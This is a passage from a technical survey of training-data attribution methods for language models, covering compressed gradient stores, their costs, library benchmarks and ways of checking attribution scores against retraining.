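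Heo and colleagues split the inverse curvature evenly between the two gradients by multiplying each by (G + λI)^(−1/2), a step they call half-whitening. The influence score then becomes an ordinary dot product. They proved that the best k numbers to store for each training example are the components of its half-whitened gradient along the top k principal directions of all the half-whitened training gradients. This choice minimizes the average squared error over the training examples, with each example's error measured on the worst possible query of a fixed size.

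If the training gradients' squared size in each direction matches the curvature σ, half-whitening changes it to σ/(σ + λ), the same ratio as in the effective dimension. With damping λ = 0.05, this is 0.95 for a direction with curvature 1 and 0.17 for one with curvature 0.01, so the store should keep the first direction.

Finding principal directions among billions of parameters is impossible, so their method, EOGP (eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection), approximates them:

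1. In each layer, rotate the gradient as EK-FAC does, half-whiten it and keep the 262,144 directions with the largest curvature.
2. Find the main principal directions of these numbers on 10,000 training texts, and keep 2,048 of them, for example.
3. For each text, store only the sign of each number, plus one scale per layer equal to their average absolute size.

For instance, the numbers (3, −1, 2, −2) become the signs (+, −, +, −) and a scale of 2, which together represent (2, −2, 2, −2). The query keeps its full precision. If it is (1, 0.5, 1, −1), the exact product is 6.5 and the approximate product is 5. A single product is therefore often wrong, but using one bit per number instead of 16 lets the same memory hold 16 times as many directions.

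For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, a full gradient takes 62.4 GB in half precision and the compressed version takes about 116 KB, roughly 540,000 times less. The matrices for step 2 take another 481 GB, regardless of how many texts are stored. In the running example, the compressed gradients for the million texts would take 58 GB and these matrices would take 240 GB. Reading both to answer a single query would take a little over two minutes, compared with 14 minutes for LoGRA's store. Keeping 256 directions per layer would reduce the matrices to 30 GB.

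The build also needs temporary disk space. The output of step 1 takes about 117 MB per text in the running example, so processing 11,000 texts at a time, as Heo and colleagues did, would require 1.3 TB. Building a store for the 32B model this way took 0.247 seconds per text on a B200 chip, slightly less than LoGRA's 0.278. These times exclude fitting the curvature. Finding the principal directions takes another 18 minutes.

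On GPT-2, EOGP with 96 KB per text had a higher LDS than LoGRA, GraSS and LoRIF with 1,536 KB. On OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, Heo and colleagues measured how closely each method reproduced EK-FAC's ranking of 1,000 texts. With less than 16 KB per text, EOGP was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. The comparison may favor EOGP because EOGP uses EK-FAC's curvature, but LoGRA and GraSS still did worse than EOGP on the 7B model when given the same curvature. Ranking 1,000 texts is also a much easier test than searching through millions.

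Storing single bits works better for some methods than others. On GPT-2 at 96 KB, the median correlation between one-bit and 16-bit scores was 0.92 for EOGP, 0.82 for LoRIF, 0.09 for LoGRA with random matrices, and negative for GraSS.

### Full gradients or their factors

A program can also store exact gradients in factorized form, as the vectors x and δ for each token. For a text of T tokens and a layer with I inputs and O outputs, this form takes T(I + O) numbers, while the full gradient takes IO. The factors are smaller when

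T < IO/(I + O).

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the factors take less space than the full matrix when the text is shorter than 2,048 tokens. At 512 tokens, they take a quarter of the space. Projecting each side to 64 numbers lowers the threshold to 32 tokens, so almost any text is better stored as a 64-by-64 matrix.

The number of queries also matters, because a program has to build each full gradient only once. At 512 tokens, the two approaches need about the same number of operations for four queries on this layer. With 16 queries, building the full gradients takes about a quarter as many operations as the other approach.

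Liu and colleagues used four H200 chips to compare dattri-LLM, which picks the more efficient form for each layer, with three other libraries. These were LogIX, which is Choe and colleagues' software; Kronfluence, which computes K-FAC and EK-FAC influence; and Bergson, which builds gradient stores and also includes TrackStar, SOURCE and MAGIC. The table shows how many 512-token training sequences each library processed per second with EK-FAC on Qwen models.

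| Library | 3B | 7B | 32B | 110B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | 116 | 83.9 | 16.1 | 5.6 |
| LogIX | 25.6 | 24.2 | 6.9 | Out of memory |
| Kronfluence | 1.0 | Out of memory | Out of memory | Out of memory |
| Bergson | 1.0 | 0.5 | Out of memory | Out of memory |

dattri-LLM and LogIX used projected gradients here, while Kronfluence and Bergson worked with full-size curvature factors, so much of the difference comes from the compression. For plain gradient products, Bergson also reached 110B and processed 4.9 sequences per second to dattri-LLM's 6.9.

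At dattri-LLM's EK-FAC speeds, a million sequences would take 13 chip-hours for the 7B model and about 200 for the 110B model. But each run covered only 512 sequences and one to four queries, so the test is weak evidence of how writing and searching a full store would perform at that size.

### The first pass over the data

Building any store still requires computing a gradient for each training text. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) shortens this computation by running the backward pass through only the last four transformer blocks. Its version of LoRIF, which also leaves out the curvature, processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 chips. In the running example, building such a store would take six to seven chip-hours, nearly all of it for the forward pass.

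Reddy and colleagues chose four blocks by checking how well gradient similarity predicted which maths problems a model had newly learned to solve. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, two blocks scored 0.65 and four scored a still modest 0.684. Six or eight blocks did little better. They used the store to remove the 20% of examples most closely aligned with unsafe answers, which requires only a rough ranking. An analyst looking for the source of one answer needs more precision, and Choe and colleagues cite evidence that a few layers don't capture an example's whole influence.

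A developer can avoid the separate pass by saving gradients while the model trains, which dattri-LLM supports without changes to the training code. Each gradient is then computed with the parameters the model had when it trained on that text. These gradients suit methods like AdamW-influence, but influence functions need gradients from the finished model.

Li and colleagues ran large tests only on fine-tuning data and left tests at full pretraining scale to future work. *GRASP* (2026) takes another approach to pretraining data, using small sketches to predict the effect of whole subsets, including interactions between their members. It ranked subsets better than other scalable methods in retraining tests, but according to the paper, frontier-scale models may behave differently.

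The 160 billion tokens in Chang and colleagues' store are also only about 1% of the 15 trillion used to pretrain Llama 3. For an 8B model and all 15 trillion tokens, EOGP's compressed gradients would occupy about 1.7 petabytes. Meta's storage system could read them in 14 minutes, but computing them would take 500,000 chip-hours.

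## Checking a cheap score against the real effect

The obvious way to check an attribution score is to remove the item and measure the effect, but the score was meant to avoid that computation. Choosing settings such as the damping takes even more computation, because each candidate setting needs its own check. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) describes retraining-based tests as requiring too much computation to be practical for choosing settings. The survey by Deng and colleagues adds that randomness in training makes the results of these tests less reliable.

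Checking a sample of scores against exact removals still takes far less compute than replacing every score with a measurement. With 50 exact removals, an analyst can estimate the typical error of a million scores about as well as that of a thousand. In the running example, 50 removals take two seconds for sentences or attention heads, but 850 chip-hours for training documents, even without repeating runs to average out the noise.

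### New masks for inputs

The analyst can check input scores by running the model on new masks and comparing its outputs with the surrogate's predictions. Running a hundred masks takes four seconds. If the true correlation between predictions and outputs is 0.8, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.04 with a hundred masks and about 0.12 with ten, so ten masks are too few to choose between two decent surrogates.

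The test masks should match the way the analyst will use the scores. A surrogate fitted to half-empty prompts may predict the outputs for other half-empty prompts well and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one sentence from the full agreement. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt should test masks that delete only a few sentences. Kang and colleagues also ran a removal test of this kind, in which they deleted the r units the surrogate ranked highest and divided the actual change in the output by the size of the original output. The result should be compared with a baseline, such as the change from deleting r random sentences, because any deletion can change the output.

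Predicting the model's outputs under new masks is a poor test of Shapley values, because even exact values can predict those outputs badly, as with the two sentences that repeat each other. A better check is to merge the 40 sentences into ten clauses, compute the clauses' exact Shapley values, which takes 41 seconds, and measure how close the sampling estimator comes to them with the same number of runs per item. This tests the estimator on the real model and prompt, though with fewer and larger units.

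### Exact patches for components

For components, the analyst can patch a random sample exactly, which takes 40 seconds for 1,000 of the 459,000 neurons. But if only 100 neurons matter, a uniform sample of 1,000 has a 20% chance of including any of them, so the check would mostly measure errors on neurons that do almost nothing. It is better to group the neurons by the size of their estimates and sample from every group, as Guided-AP does for its correction. Errors in the top groups affect the reported ranking, while large effects in the bottom groups mean the estimates missed neurons that matter.

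A sample from the bottom groups can miss many neurons with large effects. If none of 1,000 sampled low-scoring neurons has a large effect, the analyst can be 95% confident that at most 0.3% of such neurons do, but 0.3% of 459,000 is nearly 1,400. The statistical bound that accompanies AtP* is better suited to this problem because each of its runs patches many low-scoring components together. Errors also vary between prompts, so 200 patches on each of five prompts are probably more useful than 1,000 on one.

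### What the linear datamodeling score rewards

The standard test for training-data attribution is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. In the running example, retraining on 500 half-size subsets with five seeds each takes 21,000 chip-hours. Vary and colleagues reduce this compute by correcting two errors with formulas instead of extra runs.

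Noise between seeds is the larger problem. Training on each subset twice, with different seeds, is enough to estimate how much the output varies between seeds. The analyst can then subtract this noise from the variation between subsets and calculate the correlation that noise-free outputs would have had. In tests on CIFAR-10, BERT and GPT-2, two seeds per subset reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

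Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation toward zero. If the true LDS is 0.40 and the data are roughly normal, the average result is about 0.365 with ten subsets and 0.396 with 100. Averaging over more queries doesn't remove the bias, which is the same for every query. Vary and colleagues remove it using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. On CIFAR-10, estimates from 32 subsets with this correction were as accurate as estimates from 96 without it.

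In the running example, 32 subsets with two seeds each would take about 540 chip-hours. The CIFAR-10 result averages over 2,000 queries, but for one disputed answer, 32 subsets would leave a standard error of about 0.15, too large to compare good methods. Running the same test on a 600-million-parameter model would take about 41 chip-hours, but the result would apply to the original model only if the data affects both models in the same way.

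Vary and colleagues have also published the outputs of their retrained models, including 8,000 runs of GPT-2, so anyone can check an implementation against them without training anything. EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models should give a five-seed LDS of about 0.46 on the GPT-2 set.

Even when measured perfectly, LDS is a poor measure of whether a method finds the most influential documents. Suppose ten of the million documents each raise the log-probability of "the tenant" by 0.1, and each of the others raises or lowers it by 0.001. Across random half-size subsets, the small effects together produce ten times as much variance as the ten large ones. A method that scored all the small effects correctly but gave the ten documents a score of 0 would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the real outputs. Someone looking for the source of the answer needs a method that finds those ten, but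 one that found exactly those and scored everything else 0 would get only about 0.30.

The LDS also uses sums of individual scores, so it can't test predictions about joint effects. For example, suppose there are four groups of training data, arranged in two pairs, and a model learns a task only if it trains on at least one group from each pair. Every group has a Shapley value of 1/4, so the prediction for any two groups is 1/2. But the four combinations that take one group from each pair succeed, and the two that take both groups from the same pair fail. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) uses this kind of example to argue for testing predictions about subsets directly.

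Linear datamodeling scores (LDS) from different setups are not comparable. Kreer and colleagues found that every method's LDS rose when they attributed outputs to a smaller set of training examples. EK-FAC's LDS on GPT-2 was 0.39 in the LoRIF tests and 0.46 in Vary and colleagues' tests, which used a smaller dataset and averaged the scores of ten models.

### Removing documents and retraining

Counterfactual retraining tests the highest-scoring documents by removing them and training the model again. For GPT-2, Heo and colleagues ranked the training texts by their total influence on 50 validation texts, removed the top 50 to 300, retrained with five seeds, and compared the rise in perplexity with the rise after random removals. In the running example, retraining with five seeds takes 85 chip-hours for one method and one removal size. The retrained models can't be reused to test other methods,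 unlike the models for an LDS test.

Li and colleagues' LoRIF paper reports a larger version with 232,585 training sequences, ten queries and three seeds. Removing the top 128 sequences for a query raised its perplexity by 0.87 with LoRIF's ranking and 0.90 with LoGRA's, a difference too small to separate the methods. Removing the top quarter of the data raised it by 13.1 and 12.7, respectively. These increases partly reflect shorter training, because the number of epochs stayed the same. But removing the bottom quarter shortened training equally and lowered perplexity by more than 4 points for both methods, so both rankings clearly contain information about the effects of retraining.

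Li and colleagues also tested individual removals, which needed much tighter control of noise. They took 1,024 training sequences and chose 50 at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the sequences and once without each of the 50, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed shared their starting parameters and batch order, and used no dropout. When they removed a sequence, they left its batch one short instead of filling the gap, so the later batches stayed the same.

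The measured effects, averaged over the seeds, had a mean rank correlation of 0.397 with LoRIF's scores (95% interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 with LoGRA's (0.353 to 0.377). The intervals come from resampling the 487 queries and leave out the uncertainty from testing only 50 removals, so LoRIF's lead is less certain than they suggest. Both correlations are modest, even though the scores were also averaged over 50 models.

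This experiment is small enough to repeat. At the speed assumed in the running example, the 2,550 runs would take about two chip-hours for GPT-2 and 134 for the 8B model. With a single seed, as in the dattri-LLM replays, the 8B model would need only 51 runs and less than three chip-hours. The result would then apply only to that seed.

Good agreement on a short run may not carry over to a long one. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports testing metagradient scores on an 86-million-parameter model by retraining it with 1% of the data removed. The LDS was between 0.90 and 0.99 over short windows of training with 512 rows per step. It fell to −0.08 in a window of 400 steps and to 0.08 with batches of 64 rows, although the tests did not vary the number of steps and the batch size independently.

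Over the full run of 30,518 steps, the metagradient grew by at least 0.4% per step, a factor of more than 10⁵² in total, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping made all the scores finite, but the LDS was still only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. Each test used 12 subsets, so useless scores would do as well about half the time.

### Tests that avoid retraining

The tail-patch score needs only one training step on each retrieved document. For 1,000 queries with ten documents each, the steps and the scoring passes take about 17 minutes in the running example, plus the time to restore the weights after each step. Li and colleagues use a faster version from *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), which trains on all the retrieved documents in one step. They tuned the learning rate by hand because they could not reproduce the very large batches of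 the original training.

A tail patch measures the effect of adding a document to a trained model, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing it. One more copy of a common document may raise the answer's probability even though deleting a copy would change nothing. Adding a document that the model has already learned thoroughly may have little effect, even if the answer depended on it.

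The test may also favor gradient methods, because one plain gradient step changes the query's loss by about η g_q · g_z, the learning rate times GradDot's score. Yet TrackStar's tail-patch scores depended heavily on scaling gradients to length 1. Chang and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since a tail patch does not penalize documents with large gradients, and concluded that the scaling removes noise.

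Li and colleagues compared tail-patch scores with the LDS on GPT-2 and found a strong linear relationship across methods and settings. RepSim, which compares the model's activations on two texts, fell furthest from the line. The researchers suspect that similar activations don't identify the documents that would change the parameters most. The tail-patch score therefore seems reasonable for comparing gradient methods with each other, but less so for comparing them with other kinds of search.

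There is little evidence from actually removing training examples. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checked its tail-patch results by retraining without each method's top 20, 50 or 100 examples. Removing the examples chosen by its own method, DABGO, consistently caused higher losses than removing those chosen by TrackStar or two text-search methods, but the check covered only four queries.

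Heo and colleagues needed a test that would work at 32 billion parameters, so they measured how well compressed scores reproduce EK-FAC's ranking. To justify this test, they compared 28 configurations, 25 of them compressed, on GPT-2, where they could also measure the LDS. Across these configurations, the LDS had a rank correlation of 0.95 with agreement on EK-FAC's top 20 texts and 0.84 with agreement on the whole ranking.

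Using this test on larger models assumes that EK-FAC predicts retraining about as well on them as on GPT-2, which nobody has checked at 32 billion parameters. Any doubts about what influence functions estimate also apply to the reference. The high correlations are not very surprising, because most of the configurations compress some form of influence score, and a closer approximation of a decent score should usually predict retraining better.

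This test also can't show that a method is better than EK-FAC, because correcting one of EK-FAC's errors lowers the agreement. AdamW-influence did better than EK-FAC in the short replays, but it could score lower here for that reason. Agreement with EK-FAC is a good check of whether compression has damaged the scores. In the running example, computing uncompressed gradients for 1,000 texts takes only about a minute once the curvature is ready.

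### Comparison with text search

Evaluations of gradient methods should also include a keyword search, which needs no gradients and sometimes does better. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents and EK-FAC recovered 70%. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, TRAK recovered less than 10% and EK-FAC 45%. BM25, a keyword search method, did well throughout because the invented names were unique, while similarity between final-layer activations did badly.

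The gradient methods did poorly largely because the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes for words that the model predicts with near certainty. The word that states the fact then contributes little to the document's score, and irrelevant words dominate it. Yu and colleagues replaced the loss with log-odds and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one setting, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by plain gradient products from 1% to 100%.

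They then tested both changes on real facts by removing the top documents and retraining. When they removed the most documents, changing only the loss increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased it from 30% to 46%. Averaging only the top tokens mattered less here, changing the drop by at most six points in either direction. The better loss needs no extra passes, so it is worth trying before a larger gradient store.

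Passages that state a fact can influence the model less than those a gradient method finds. In a test on Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues found that tail patches on sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.41 for sentences chosen by BM25 and 0.90 for those chosen by TrackStar, a gradient method. When TrackStar searched the web corpus for moderately common facts, close to 40% of its top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it. For a question about a man's native language, for example, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which suggests Dutch.

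A tail patch tests only the finished model, so these results don't show that the passages stating a fact were unimportant during training. Chang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text.

Keyword search does badly when the behavior doesn't depend on shared wording. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reports a search for 438 planted "howdy" examples among 5,000. On a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the area under the precision-recall curve for the top 100 results was 0.27 for BM25, 0.30 for text embeddings and 0.90 for TrackStar. One influence method, ZO-Inf, scored about 0.09, the same as a random ranking would.

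The best method depends on the question. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) compared data attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler baselines were sometimes competitive. An analyst can run the same removal test on the top documents from a keyword search and from the gradient method. If removing the keyword search's documents does as much damage, the search is enough for that kind of query.

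The table lists common signs of trouble and what to try for each.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on new masks stay poor as runs increase | Parts of the prompt interact | Model the interactions or merge dependent sentences |
| Exact patches show large effects for low-scoring components | Saturation or cancellation | Use AtP*'s fixes and patch more components exactly |
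| The same long documents top the list for unrelated queries | Large gradients | Scale each gradient to length 1 |
| A document known to state the fact ranks low | The model predicts its key words with near certainty | Use log-odds gradients and try scoring only the top tokens |
| The LDS rises as seeds are added | Noise between training runs | Train each subset twice and apply the noise correction |
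| The LDS is high but removing the top documents changes little | Many small effects, or other documents with the same content | Remove larger groups, including near-copies |
| Scores match a short replay but not a longer one | Errors that grow with each update | Attribute over shorter windows and check each by retraining |
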